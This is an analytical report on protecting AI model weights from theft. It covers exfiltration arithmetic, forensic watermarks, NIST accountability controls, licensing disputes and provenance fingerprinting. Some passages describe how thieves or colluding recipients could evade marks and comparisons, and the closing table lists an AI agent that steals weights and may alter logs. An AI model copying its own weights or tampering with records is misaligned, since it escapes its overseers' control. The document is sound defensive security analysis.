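days needed = model size × compressed fraction ÷ outgoing bits available to the thief per day

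chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^(days needed)

Under the paper's assumptions, a thief could extract at most 4.8×10⁹ bits a day from a service that produces only text. The paper also assumes that the model is 2.88×10¹³ bits, that it can be compressed to 1/32 of that size, and that the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing the attack on any given day. The table shows the results under these assumptions and then under different ones. All the results are calculated, since nobody has measured such an attack.

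| Case | Days needed | Chance that the theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | About 188 | About 83% |
| Outgoing bits cut tenfold | About 1,875 | About 15% |
| Daily detection raised tenfold, to 1% | About 188 | About 15% |
| Both changes together | About 1,875 | Less than one in 100 million |
| Original assumptions plus a watermark | About 188 | About 83% |

Cutting bandwidth gives the developer more days in which to notice the attack, while better detection raises the chance of noticing it on any given day. These effects multiply, so the two measures together leave the thief almost no chance. The 15% in the bandwidth row overstates the thief's prospects, because the theft would take more than five years and the model would probably have lost most of its value by then.

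This is the prevention view's best quantitative evidence, but the numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the average customer also received one image a day, the thief would have 51 times as much outgoing data to use. The theft would then take less than four days and succeed more than 99% of the time. Cutting bandwidth tenfold would still leave the thief a 96% chance of success, so a developer of such a service would need a much deeper cut. Brown and colleagues describe the 0.1% detection rate as highly situational. They also acknowledge that in their model, a more active thief is no easier to detect.

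Compression to 1/32 of the original size is also extreme. In the paper's closest test, which used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and slightly milder compression, the recovered copy scored 48.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, compared with 56.5% for the original and about 25% for guessing. The thief would therefore get a noticeably worse model. However, Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models lose less when compressed, although they tested nothing close to 1.8 trillion parameters.

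The calculation also excludes insiders who could carry the weights out on a storage device, for whom network speed is irrelevant. To stop them, a standard would need to require searches, supervision and restricted access.

The watermark's row couldn't have come out any other way, because the model ends at the moment of theft and so can't count any benefit that comes afterwards. It has no term for what the thief does with the weights, how soon the developer learns of the loss, or whether the same route stays open for another theft. It also begins with an attack already under way, so the 83% would stay the same even if marks discouraged some people from trying. The row confirms that a watermark doesn't obstruct a theft in progress, which supporters of marking don't dispute. Brown and colleagues recommend a forensic watermark in the same paper, so they evidently don't treat the chance of a successful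 theft as the only measure of a defence.

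## The view that tracing a stolen copy is a security goal of its own

Brown and colleagues, whose paper also supplied the prevention view's best numbers, make the fullest case for tracing. They give three reasons for putting a forensic watermark in a model's weights. The watermark lets a developer recognise a stolen model in the wild, it shows when and where the theft happened so that the developer can strengthen its safeguards, and it supports legal action. They call the technique "both effective and cheap".

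The second of these reasons has the most to do with security, and it is the only one of the three that always needs a per-copy mark. A court can decide who owns a model without knowing which server it was stolen from, but a security team needs to identify that server because whatever let the thief in may still be there.

The endorsement is limited, because Brown and colleagues compared the watermark in detail with only two other changes to the weights. One was extra training that made the weights 3 to 10% harder to compress. If a thief had to send 10% more data, the chance of success in their model of the theft would fall only from about 83% to 81%. The other was to rotate some of the weights at intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They found that an attacker could get round this with a standard matrix calculation. They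 therefore ranked the watermark above two weak alternatives, but not above limits on outgoing data, which they describe as among the most straightforward and effective defences.

### How the mark works

Brown and colleagues adapted their scheme from earlier watermarks that other researchers had designed to prove ownership. They mean it for every layer of a model but tried it on one. The software embeds the mark in five steps:

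1. It writes a payload of 128 bits that names the time and the origin of the copy, such as a data centre or a server. An appendix describes the payload as a timestamp alone, but a timestamp rarely needs more than 64 bits, so a location would fit too.
2. It applies an error-correcting code, which adds check bits so that the developer can repair a damaged payload later. With zeros as filler, the 128 bits grow to 640.
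3. It picks a secret set of *R* weights in the layer and gives each of the 640 bits its own random pattern of plus and minus signs across all of them. For a 1 the software adds the pattern to the weights, and for a 0 it subtracts it. The patterns lie on top of one another, so no bit depends on any single weight.
4. It sets the size of each pattern according to how much the layer's weights normally vary.
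5. It runs a small batch of ordinary text (2,048 tokens) through the layer and works out the direction in which training on that text would push the selected weights. It then removes whatever part of the mark points in that direction, so that ordinary training should disturb the mark less.

In symbols, the change to selected weight *r*, before the last step, is

Δw_r = γ × (b₁S₁,r + b₂S₂,r + … + b₆₄₀S₆₄₀,r), with γ = 6σ/√R

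where each *b* is +1 or −1 depending on the bit, each *S* is the sign in that bit's pattern, and σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights.

To read a bit, the developer multiplies each selected weight by the matching sign and adds up the results. The original weights mostly cancel, because the pattern adds about half of them and subtracts the rest, leaving random noise of about σ√R. The bit's own pattern doesn't cancel, so it contributes γR, which is 6σ√R. The 6 in the formula therefore makes the signal six times as large as the noise from the original weights. If R is much larger than 640, so that the patterns interfere little with one another, the developer should almost never misread a bit in an untouched copy.

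The fifth step probably contributes less to the mark's survival than its place in the scheme suggests. A random pattern across thousands of weights is already almost at right angles to any one direction, so the step removes very little of the pattern. The step may do more to keep the mark from harming the model. Brown and colleagues report no run without the step, so their results can't show what it contributes.

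#### What the time and place mean

The payload records when the developer marked the copy, which was before the theft. To date a theft closely, the developer has to keep replacing the marks. If it re-marks a server's copy every day, a readable payload narrows the theft to one day, whereas a mark from the day of installation shows only that the theft happened after that. Brown and colleagues store the results of the text batch so that a server can reuse them for repeated marking, which suggests they had frequent replacement in mind.

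Even then, the payload shows only when the thief read that layer, and in their model a theft can take months. If every layer carried its own timestamp, the spread of dates in the stolen file could show roughly how long the theft lasted.

The developer would need to interpret the location in the payload with similar care. A thief might read the weights on one server, gather them on a second and send them out through a third. The payload would identify only the first server, so the developer would still have to find the other two.

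### The results and the error-correcting code

Marking the layer took about 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, once the weights and the text batch were in memory. Brown and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens of instructions and answers. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole payload without error.

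Brown and colleagues present the second result as a consequence of the first, and as they describe the code, it doesn't follow. They use a type of code called BCH, with the parameters (511, 447). It turns 447 message bits into 511, which leaves 64 check bits. A BCH code of this length needs up to nine check bits for each error it can correct, so 64 are enough for seven errors. Seven wrong bits in 511 is 1.4%. At an error rate of 3% there would be about 15, roughly twice as many as the code is built to repair. (The textbook code for seven errors has 448 message bits, so the 447 may be a slip or may reflect an extra parity bit.)

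Shortening the code would make the figures fit. Only 128 of the 447 message bits carry the payload, and the other 319 are zeros the software added as filler. A decoder can set those positions to zero and ignore any damage to them. That leaves 192 uncertain bits, and seven errors in 192 is 3.6%. Brown and colleagues describe the filler but not a decoder that uses it this way. Even a shortened code would have little margin, since at a true error rate of 3%, chance alone would produce more than seven errors in roughly one attempt in five.

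The most likely explanation is that the actual error rate was well below 3%. Brown and colleagues report that fine-tuning changed the signal's strength very little, and a signal that stays close to its starting level of six times the noise would cause hardly any errors. So the payload may really have been recovered, even though the stated error rate doesn't explain it.

A developer could also fix this weakness easily by using the filler positions for check bits. A BCH code of the same length could then carry the 128-bit payload and correct at least 42 errors, or about 8% of the bits. A standard that specified how much damage a payload must survive would encourage developers to use such a code.

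### What the test leaves out

The main gap is that Brown and colleagues didn't test the watermark against the kind of theft that the rest of their paper describes. In their scenario, the thief drastically compresses the weights before sending them, then repairs the damage with more training. In their compression experiments, the repair took 50 million tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The watermark test involved no compression and only 1.2 million tokens of training.

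The watermark might still survive compression, because it is spread across many weights and detection adds up small traces from each. But compression saves space by discarding fine detail in the weights, which could include a faint random pattern like the watermark. This would be easy to test, because Brown and colleagues already had both the compression method and the watermark.

Brown and colleagues also didn't measure how well the model performed after marking, but the formula gives some idea of the risk. Each selected weight receives 640 overlapping contributions, so with a million selected weights the typical change is about 15% of the layer's normal variation, and with 10,000 it is about one and a half times that variation. They don't say how many weights they selected, but the total disturbance is the same either way, equivalent to the combined squared size of about 23,000 ordinary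 weights. A layer like this one usually holds millions, so the harm is probably slight, but a developer would want to measure it before marking a model that customers rely on. Marking every layer would multiply the disturbance.

Finally, the test covered only one layer, on the assumption that others would behave similarly, and didn't include any deliberate attempt to remove the mark. It supports the fairly modest claim that light further training doesn't erase the mark when the person doing the training isn't trying to erase it.

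"Cheap" needs a similar qualification, because 0.1 seconds is only the computing time. A developer would also have to guard the secret patterns, control the software allowed to write to the weights, and record which copy it marked and when. If it signs its model files, it would have to sign them again after every re-marking, because each mark changes the file. This is ordinary work for a company that already keeps its weights under tight control, but it would take far more effort than the marking itself.

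### Accountability as an aim of security

The other argument comes from ordinary security practice. NIST's glossary defines accountability as a "security goal" that requires an entity's actions to be traceable uniquely to that entity. According to the glossary, this supports, among other things, deterrence, fault isolation, intrusion detection and prevention, recovery and legal action. Brown and colleagues give many of the same reasons for marking weights.

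NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* also gives accountability its own family of controls. One of them, AU-3, requires logs to establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. Another, AU-2, requires organisations to explain why the events they log are adequate for investigating incidents afterwards. Investigation after an incident is therefore already an accepted purpose of security controls. This weakens the argument that watermarks should be excluded because they help only after a theft, although logs have other uses as well.

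A per-copy mark narrows down which logs investigators have to read, and it can also help when those logs are unreliable. According to course material from Tampere University, entries may be protected once they are stored in a log but still be false because someone manipulated them before they were recorded. An intruder who controls a server may be able to falsify what it logs, but the copy they take still contains the mark when it leaves the server.

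SR-4(2), "Track and Trace", one of the catalogue's supply-chain controls, is a closer parallel to per-copy marks than logging is. It has an organisation give unique identities to chosen systems and critical components, for example with serial numbers or radio tags. NIST adds that the identification should be good enough to support a forensic investigation after a supply-chain compromise. A copy of the weights being sent to a cloud company or a bank could reasonably count as a critical component. A serial number in the file's header would then satisfy the control's wording, but a thief could delete it in seconds, whereas a watermark is meant to be harder to remove.

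#### Where a mark falls short of non-repudiation

Non-repudiation, a stricter aim, means that people can't credibly deny what they did. Under AU-10, an organisation must have "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed a particular action. A watermark doesn't provide this evidence because it identifies a copy rather than a person.

Anyone who can read Brown and colleagues' mark can also forge it, because reading and writing it use the same secret patterns. This further weakens the mark as evidence. If the developer accused the bank of a leak, the bank could answer that someone at the developer had written the bank's payload into another copy. A digital signature avoids this problem because only the signer holds the private key.

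NIST mentions digital receipts as one way to achieve non-repudiation. The bank could sign a receipt for the exact marked file it accepted, which would stop it from later claiming to have received a different one. But the developer made that file and might have kept a copy, so the receipt wouldn't prove that the leak came from the bank.

How much this matters depends on how the evidence will be used. Tampere University's material distinguishes legal responsibility from the technical investigation of an incident, and notes that the first may require stronger evidence. A mark that a court might not accept can still give a security team reason to check the bank's logs first, and the team can look elsewhere if it finds nothing there.

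### Marks in incident response

Tracing helps most once a developer knows that a copy has leaked. NIST (2025) issued new incident response guidance meant to reduce both the number and impact of incidents, so the response to one theft is partly an effort to prevent another. Item RS.AN-03 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk, calls for analysis of what took place in an incident and of its root cause, as reproduced in Packt's *Incident analysis (RS.AN)*. The trade publication SecurityWeek similarly describes the work after an incident as finding out what happened, why, and how to stop it from happening again.

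A per-copy mark shortens the first part of that work. Suppose a developer runs its model on 20 servers, re-marks each copy weekly and keeps two years of logs. When a stolen file appears, the theft could have begun on any of the 20 servers in any of 104 weeks, or 2,080 combinations. If investigators can read the mark's payload, they can narrow these to one and then look for who or what read the weights on that server during that week.

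The mark can also help the developer decide what to do in the meantime. If a cautious developer doesn't know where a leak came from, it might have to suspend every outside copy and treat all of its own servers as compromised. If the payload points to the bank's copy, the developer can cut off the bank first and keep the cloud service running while it investigates. It still shouldn't assume the cloud service is safe, because an intruder who could steal the bank's copy may have broken into both.

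The advantage grows with the number of copies, so a developer that runs hundreds of them in other companies' data centres has the most to gain. If a developer keeps its weights in one place, a mark adds no information about location, although the timestamp may still help.

However, a mark can't show the root cause of a theft. It might show that the copy came from server 14 in the second week of March, but not whether the thief used a stolen password, a flaw in the software or a bribed technician. Investigators need logs for that, and the logs may have been deleted if the copy surfaces long after the theft. NIST's control AU-11 lets each organisation decide how long to keep its logs, and an enhancement to that control covers retrieving them years later. If a standard required marking but set no minimum period for keeping logs, a developer could learn which server the copy came from and when,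 but have no records left to check.

If the payload identifies an outside company, the relevant logs belong to that company. Another NIST control, AU-16, covers coordinating and sharing such records between organisations. A developer would want the bank to agree in its contract, before delivery, to share its logs, because it might be slow to hand them over once it comes under suspicion.

### Whether a mark detects a theft

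SI-20 is meant to find out whether data has left the organization, so supporters of marking can also describe a mark as a late form of detection.

Tampere University's material distinguishes intrusion detection, which looks for attacks, from accountability, which also requires tracing actions to whoever performed them. That distinction is hard to maintain when each copy of the weights carries its own mark. A developer that reads the bank's payload in a file on a public website learns both that its weights have leaked and that the bank's copy was the source. A standard that allowed marks for detection but not for attribution would have to require developers to put less information in the payload, which would make the mark less useful without making the weights any safer.

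But a mark helps trace a stolen copy only if someone searches for suspicious copies and tests them. The only related control that NIST lists for SI-20 is AU-13, which covers this search. Under AU-13, an organisation regularly monitors chosen public sources, such as code-sharing platforms, for its own information, and decides in advance whom to notify and what else to do if it finds any. If a standard adopted SI-20 without AU-13, developers could mark their weights without anyone looking for stolen copies.

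Even a diligent search can't find a copy that the thief runs privately. If the thief sells access through a website but keeps the file private, the developer can't read Brown and colleagues' mark and would need a backdoor watermark or an intrinsic fingerprint.

If the thief publishes the file, the developer usually doesn't need a watermark to recognise it. The developer can compare the published weights with its own, and the two would remain similar after light further training. A mark that shows only whose model it is therefore adds little. But the comparison can't show which of several identical copies was stolen, so marking is easier to justify as a way to trace the stolen copy than as a way to recognise the model.

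Timing also weakens the detection argument. In the 188-day theft that Brown and colleagues modelled, the thief doesn't have a complete copy until about six months after the transfer begins, and may wait much longer before using it openly.

A warning that late can still help the developer protect its other models. In its discussion of SI-23, the control for splitting information across several systems, NIST suggests that an organisation could split up its remaining information if tainting provides evidence that some has been lost.

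## The view that watermarking is a tool for licensing and ownership disputes

Researchers developed weight watermarks to settle who owns a model, so some people would leave the technique to contracts and courts. They can also argue that a watermark works best in a licensing dispute, where the developer knows who received each copy and can sue. The researchers state a commercial purpose, but that doesn't mean they oppose including watermarks in security standards.

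### The commercial origin of weight watermarks

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues believed their 2017 paper, *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, was the first attempt to watermark a neural network. They expected people to buy and sell trained models on platforms like Google Play or the App Store, and wanted to "protect the rights to shared trained models". They also planned for a platform that inserts the watermark on the copyright holder's behalf.

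Their method adds the mark during training. The owner chooses a secret table of random numbers, *X*, with one row for each bit of the payload. To read bit *j* from a layer's weights *w*, the owner calculates

b_j = 1 if X_j1·w₁ + X_j2·w₂ + … ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

In an unmarked network, these sums are positive or negative by chance. To control them, Uchida and colleagues trained the network to minimise E = E₀ + λE_R, where E₀ is the ordinary training error, E_R is a penalty for sums with the wrong sign, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large network has many about equally good solutions, so the penalty can steer training towards one whose sums encode the payload. In a small image-recognition network, the test error was 7.97% with a 256-bit payload and 8.04% without the mark. They also report that the watermark remained complete after they deleted 65% of the parameters.

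Uchida and colleagues rejected the quicker method of writing bits directly into a trained network because it made the network worse at its task. Brown and colleagues' forensic mark uses that method, which is another reason to measure how the mark affects performance. But a language model's layer has far more room for a mark than the few hundred averaged weights in Uchida and colleagues' 2017 experiment.

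Uchida and colleagues expected two attacks, fine-tuning and compression. An honest customer might do either to make a model more useful or cheaper to run, so a watermark's ability to survive them matters commercially even if nobody is trying to remove it.

The stated purpose had changed little eight years later. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a scheme in which a model memorises chosen data, and the owner later looks for traces of that memory in the probabilities the model gives to words. The scheme's purpose is copyright protection, as in the survey by Xu and colleagues.

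But some of this literature also addressed security. Uchida and colleagues had already suggested giving each recipient an individual mark so that an owner could track the copies. Xu and colleagues describe two situations that call for protection. In one, someone breaches an open model's licence, for example by selling a model licensed only for non-commercial use. In the other, a private model leaks through an employee or a cyberattack, which they say can cause "severe intellectual property and security concerns".

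### Why a licensing dispute suits a mark

Suppose the bank from the earlier example breaks its contract and sells public access to the developer's model under another name. The developer knows that the bank has a copy and knows which payload it contains. The developer can buy access and test the model with secret questions. The bank also has assets, and a court can enforce the contract.

None of this applies if a foreign intelligence service copies the weights from the developer's own cluster. It never signed a contract and may run the model only in private. A court order would probably have no effect on it.

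A mark identifies the copy that leaked and not the person who leaked it, but this also matters less under a contract. The bank can agree to be liable for any leak of its copy, whether an employee or an intruder was responsible. The developer then has to prove only that the leaked copy was the bank's. The bank could still claim that the developer forged the mark, but in a civil case the developer usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, and doesn't need the "irrefutable evidence" that NIST requires for non-repudiation.

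### Different secret questions for each recipient

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) present a scheme for developers who share their weights with several companies. They call the marks fingerprints, but the marks are backdoor watermarks because they are inserted by training. The developer checks for the marks by asking the model questions, so the scheme assumes that the companies offer the model to the public.

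Each mark is a secret question-and-answer pair. In the paper's example, an ordinary model asked "What is the official language of Germany?" answers "German", while the marked model answers "Deutsch", a sensible but less common answer. One such answer is weak evidence, but a service that gives hundreds of them is almost certainly running the marked model.

The answer has to be unusual enough to identify the model, but not so strange that learning it damages the model. The software therefore takes the model's ranking of possible next tokens, excludes the most likely ones, up to 80% of the total probability, and picks at random from the next three. The answers chosen this way had an average probability of 1.4% before the marking.

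Nasery and colleagues also limit the damage by repeatedly pulling the weights back towards their original values and mixing in text from the original model. With these precautions, they inserted 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and reported no significant drop in its scores on standard tests. Earlier schemes had embedded at most about 100 pairs. The new questions are in ordinary English, so a company hosting the model can't filter them out as it could strings of random tokens.

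Not all the pairs survive further training. After Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned a model containing 1,024 pairs on a public set of instructions, 77% of the pairs still worked. Without the precautions, 97% still worked, but the marked model's test score was 58.0 instead of 61.1. More than 60% survived with 8,192 pairs, the largest number in their main survival test, so that test doesn't show how many of the 24,576 would last.

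A developer needs many question-and-answer pairs, partly because using one as evidence may reveal it. Other companies can then block that question, so Nasery and colleagues advise assuming that each pair works only once.

More questions also reduce the risk of accusing an innocent company. If the developer asks *M* questions and makes an accusation only when more than *m* answers match, the chance of a false accusation is at most

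exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²),

where *k* is the number of tokens from which the software picked each answer, here three, and *m* is greater than M/k. With 100 questions and a threshold of 60 matches, the chance is less than one in a million. This holds only if the random choices behind the answers stay secret.

#### How the answers identify a recipient

Suppose a developer has six secret pairs and gives four recipients three pairs each:

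| Recipient | Pairs in its copy |
|---|---|
| Cloud company | 1, 2, 3 |
| Bank | 1, 4, 5 |
| Insurer | 2, 4, 6 |
| University | 3, 5, 6 |

If an unauthorised service gives the secret answers to questions 1, 4 and 5, it matches all three of the bank's pairs but only one pair from each of the other recipients. The developer can conclude that the service is running the bank's copy.

The bank and the insurer could try to avoid detection by running both copies and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagree. They would still give the secret answer to question 4, because both copies give it. The developer would then suspect these two companies, since no other recipient has pair 4. If every pair belonged to only one recipient, the two companies would refuse all the marked questions and the developer would learn nothing.

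But if the university joined them, the three would have no pair in common and could avoid giving any secret answer. The developer therefore needs many more pairs. Nasery and colleagues assign each pair to each copy at random with a fixed probability. The developer asks every question and, for each secret answer the model gives, adds a point to every recipient whose copy has that pair. The developer then identifies the recipient with the highest score as the source.

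They tested this with 2,048 copies and three colluding recipients. Each copy had a 24.3% chance of containing any given pair. Detection was nearly perfect once there were more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 per copy. With 2,048 pairs, three copies have about 29 in common, so the colluders give about 29 secret answers even if they refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree. If all the pairs still work, each colluder scores about 29, while an uninvolved recipient typically scores about 7.

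The method is guaranteed to catch only one of the colluders, though in this example all three would tie for the highest score. Catching one also becomes much harder in larger groups. Nasery and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of pairs that grows in proportion to 2^K × K^(K+1), where *K* is the number of colluders, so going from three colluders to five multiplies that number by about 770. They don't expect this to matter much in practice, because colluders who run five copies for every question pay five times as much for computing.

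That cost argument doesn't apply if the colluders average their copies' weights into a single model, which costs no more to run than one copy. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that for image generators, such averaging can easily produce a model whose mark doesn't reliably match any participant's. The paper instead proposes marking the copies so that combining them doesn't produce an effective model. The result may not carry over to language models, but a developer with many recipients would want to test whether its marks survive averaging before relying on them in court.

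### Two leaks by recipients

In both leaks that RAND counted, the weights had already gone to outsiders. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for access. In early March, someone posted them online for anyone to download. If each researcher's copy had contained its own mark, Meta could have identified the leaked copy.

Mistral's leak in January 2024 is more useful evidence because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, mentioned a watermark. Users had wondered whether Mistral had leaked the model, known as Miqu, deliberately. According to VentureBeat, Mensch wrote that the customer's employee had "leaked a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". (Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer digits to save space.)

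Mensch didn't say in the statement that the watermark helped Mistral identify the customer, or even that each customer's copy had a different one. He wrote that Mistral had made the model to start working quickly with "a few selected customers", so Mistral might have found the source by asking them. The employee might also have confessed. The case shows that a developer used a watermark on weights it gave to customers, but not that the watermark worked.

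The leak also did less damage than the theft of a current frontier model would. Mensch described the model as an old one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", and Mistral had built it by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

### Disputes over reused models

Watermarks seem to have played no role in two prominent recent arguments over who built which model, which suggests that they are not yet a normal tool for ownership disputes.

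In July 2025, someone using the name HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The main evidence was an intrinsic fingerprint. Zhang (2025) reported that HonestAGI had found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters, the weights that control how a model relates words in a text to one another. HonestAGI also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. But a company can reuse another's code without taking its weights, so the notice wasn't proof that Huawei had used Qwen's weights.

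Huawei's research lab denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, although The Decoder found that an archived copy was still available. The dispute doesn't appear to have been resolved publicly. If Alibaba had watermarked its model in advance and could show when it had done so, the watermark could have been stronger evidence than a correlation that people had to interpret afterwards.

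In the other dispute, the coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed the connection after users noticed references to Kimi and asked about it. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery, and neither article mentions a watermark.

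Cursor turned out to have permission. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot's Kimi account said that Cursor had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership". A watermark could have shown that Composer 2 came from Kimi, but not whether Cursor was allowed to use Kimi, which only the commercial agreements could establish.

The mark would also have needed to survive much more training than a short round of fine-tuning. A Cursor employee said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the original Kimi model, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much.

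An earlier case ended similarly. Xu and colleagues describe how, in 2024, the team behind Llama3-V released a model based on another open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper credit. The team acknowledged this after public criticism and withdrew its model.

Developers of open models rarely report using watermarks either. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. None of the documentation mentioned watermarking or other methods of tracing a model's origin. They warn that a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it. They also suggest that developers could enforce licences without inserting a watermark, by matching related models.

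These findings weaken the commercial view somewhat. Researchers designed watermarks for licensing, but there is little public evidence that companies depend on them for it. Companies might use them more in private agreements than this evidence suggests, since they have little reason to publicise a dispute.

### Marks and trade-secret law

A developer whose weights leak may also want to sue for theft of a trade secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and EU law has a similar test. Marking each copy could help show that the developer tracked who had the weights and was prepared to enforce its confidentiality agreements. But a mark doesn't restrict access, so it would only supplement evidence of access controls and signed agreements. Unlike a visible stamp on a document, a hidden mark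 also doesn't warn recipients that the file is confidential. A mark is probably more useful for proving that the defendant's model came from the developer's.

### When a licensing tool covers a security leak

The best reply to the commercial view is that a leak can be both a breach of contract and a security failure. Cloud companies host frontier models, and a developer might give weights to a government customer or an outside evaluator. If an intruder steals the evaluator's copy and publishes it, the developer has to find out whose copy leaked, just as it would if the evaluator had broken its contract by publishing the weights. Nasery and colleagues' scheme works in both cases, because the developer can download the published weights, run the model and test it with the secret questions.

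The commercial origin of watermarking therefore matters little, just as serial numbers serve both warranty claims and the supply-chain tracing that NIST describes. It matters more whether the conditions that make a watermark useful still hold after a theft. If a model is stolen from an outside holder, the developer still knows who received each copy, but it can't test the stolen model if the thief keeps it private.

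A developer that marks its weights only to enforce licences has no reason to mark the copies on its own servers, since there is no customer to sue over them. Leaving watermarking entirely to contracts would therefore also leave those copies unmarked.

Commercial incentives may also be too weak where there is a contract. A developer will weigh the cost of marking a customer's copy against the money it might lose, but the theft of a dangerous model could harm people outside the agreement. After a leak, the developer and the customer might also prefer to settle privately, even if the intruder got in through a flaw that other companies holding the model still need to fix.

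## What a mark adds against each kind of thief

An inserted mark mainly helps a developer identify which copy of its model leaked, since a developer that still has the original can often recognise the model without a mark. Whether the developer ever identifies the copy depends on what the thief does with it.

### Recognising a stolen model without a mark

If the developer gets hold of the stolen file, it can compare the weights with its own. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that compares two models' weights at the same sampled positions, along with some summary statistics for each layer. In tests, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 models with documented origins and made no false matches among 107 pairs of models from different families. The paper describes this as "no errors at this scale". The qualifier is fair, because zero errors in 107 independent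 trials would still be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%.

Moderate compression doesn't hide a model from this kind of comparison. A copy of Mistral-7B compressed to roughly four bits per weight scored 0.998 against the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The thief in Brown and colleagues' scenario compresses much further, to half a bit per weight, so this result doesn't show whether the comparison would work there.

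A thief can also defeat a position-by-position comparison by reordering the numbers inside the model in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, get round this by measuring how the model processes text. Each layer of a language model receives a list of numbers, *h*, and passes on a changed list. For each of 200 texts and each layer *l*, they record:

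- ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖ ÷ ‖h_l‖, the size of the layer's change relative to the list it received;
- the difference between that figure and the same figure for the previous layer;
- ‖h_{l+1} − h_0‖, the distance the list has moved from its starting point.

All three come from the lengths of lists, and reordering a list doesn't change its length. The software then standardises the figures and scores how similar they are in the two models. It treats the models as related if the score is 0.5 or more.

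Tang and colleagues tested the method on 56 models from seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. It classified every pair correctly. At the same threshold, REEF, a 2024 predecessor that compares the lists themselves, misclassified all 672 unrelated pairs as related, partly because separately trained models come to represent text in similar ways.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than 672 pairs would suggest, because the pairs come from only 21 pairings of families and many repeat much the same comparison. The largest models tested also have only about 14 billion parameters. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which in practice usually means having the file.

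Comparing weights is less reliable for distantly related models. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) examined more than 110 model pairs and found that earlier methods did not reliably distinguish different-sized models in the same series from unrelated models. This matters little for theft, because a stolen copy descends directly from the original's weights, and the earlier methods gave high scores to models with a shared base.

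#### When the developer can only ask questions

Some thieves will offer the model only through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recognise a model through an API by using the order of its training texts. Language models tend to remember later texts better than earlier ones. The owner samples the training texts, measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether the later texts get higher probabilities.

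If the owner shuffled the texts at random before training, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, and the owner can calculate exactly how likely that is. With 100,000 texts, a rank correlation of only 0.018 would have about a one in 100 million chance of arising by coincidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the method on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of a coincidence was on the order of one in 100 million or less.

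To test a suspect model, the owner needs its own training records, which a frontier developer should have, and the suspect model's token probabilities, which a service may not reveal. The owner can estimate these probabilities from the model's answers, but that is likely to take many more queries. A positive result shows only that the suspect model depends in some way on the owner's training run. A model trained on the original model's answers could also depend on that run without containing any of the original weights.

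Comparing answers alone gives weaker evidence. In *DistDNA* (2026), Hu, Yu and colleagues collected four answers to each of 20 prompts and tried to match them to one of 115 known models. They picked the right one 81% or 90% of the time, depending on the matching method. Every model they tested was on the list, so the figures don't show how often the method would wrongly match a model from outside it. An even simpler method relies on the number of tokens a service reports for each prompt. It worked perfectly in development but recognised only half of the eligible pairs in a later test (*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, 2026).

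Like other intrinsic fingerprints, none of these methods can tell identical copies apart.

### Six kinds of thief

The table covers a developer that has given each copy its own mark and keeps ordinary access logs. The entries are judgements about typical cases, because there is little public evidence on most of them.

| Thief | Would anyone examine the copy? | What logs would show | What the mark would add | What the developer could do |
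|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless or disloyal recipient | Probably, as a file or through an API | Who received a copy, but little after delivery | Whose copy leaked | Cut off the recipient, claim damages |
| Insider who publishes | Almost certainly, as a file | Often a short list of people | The server and period, or one person's copy | Dismiss, sue or report the insider |
| Criminal group | Perhaps, from a sample or a sale | An intrusion, unless the group altered the logs | The server and period | Close the way in, involve the police |
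| Competitor | Perhaps, usually through an API | Little, if an employee had legitimate access | The copy, once the mark is readable | Sue, ask a court to order an inspection |
| State service | Rarely | Possibly nothing, or traces from years ago | Nothing unless the copy surfaces | Close the way in, inform the government |
| AI agent | Perhaps, as a file on a rented computer | A detailed record, unless the agent altered it | The server and period | Ask the host to shut the copy down |

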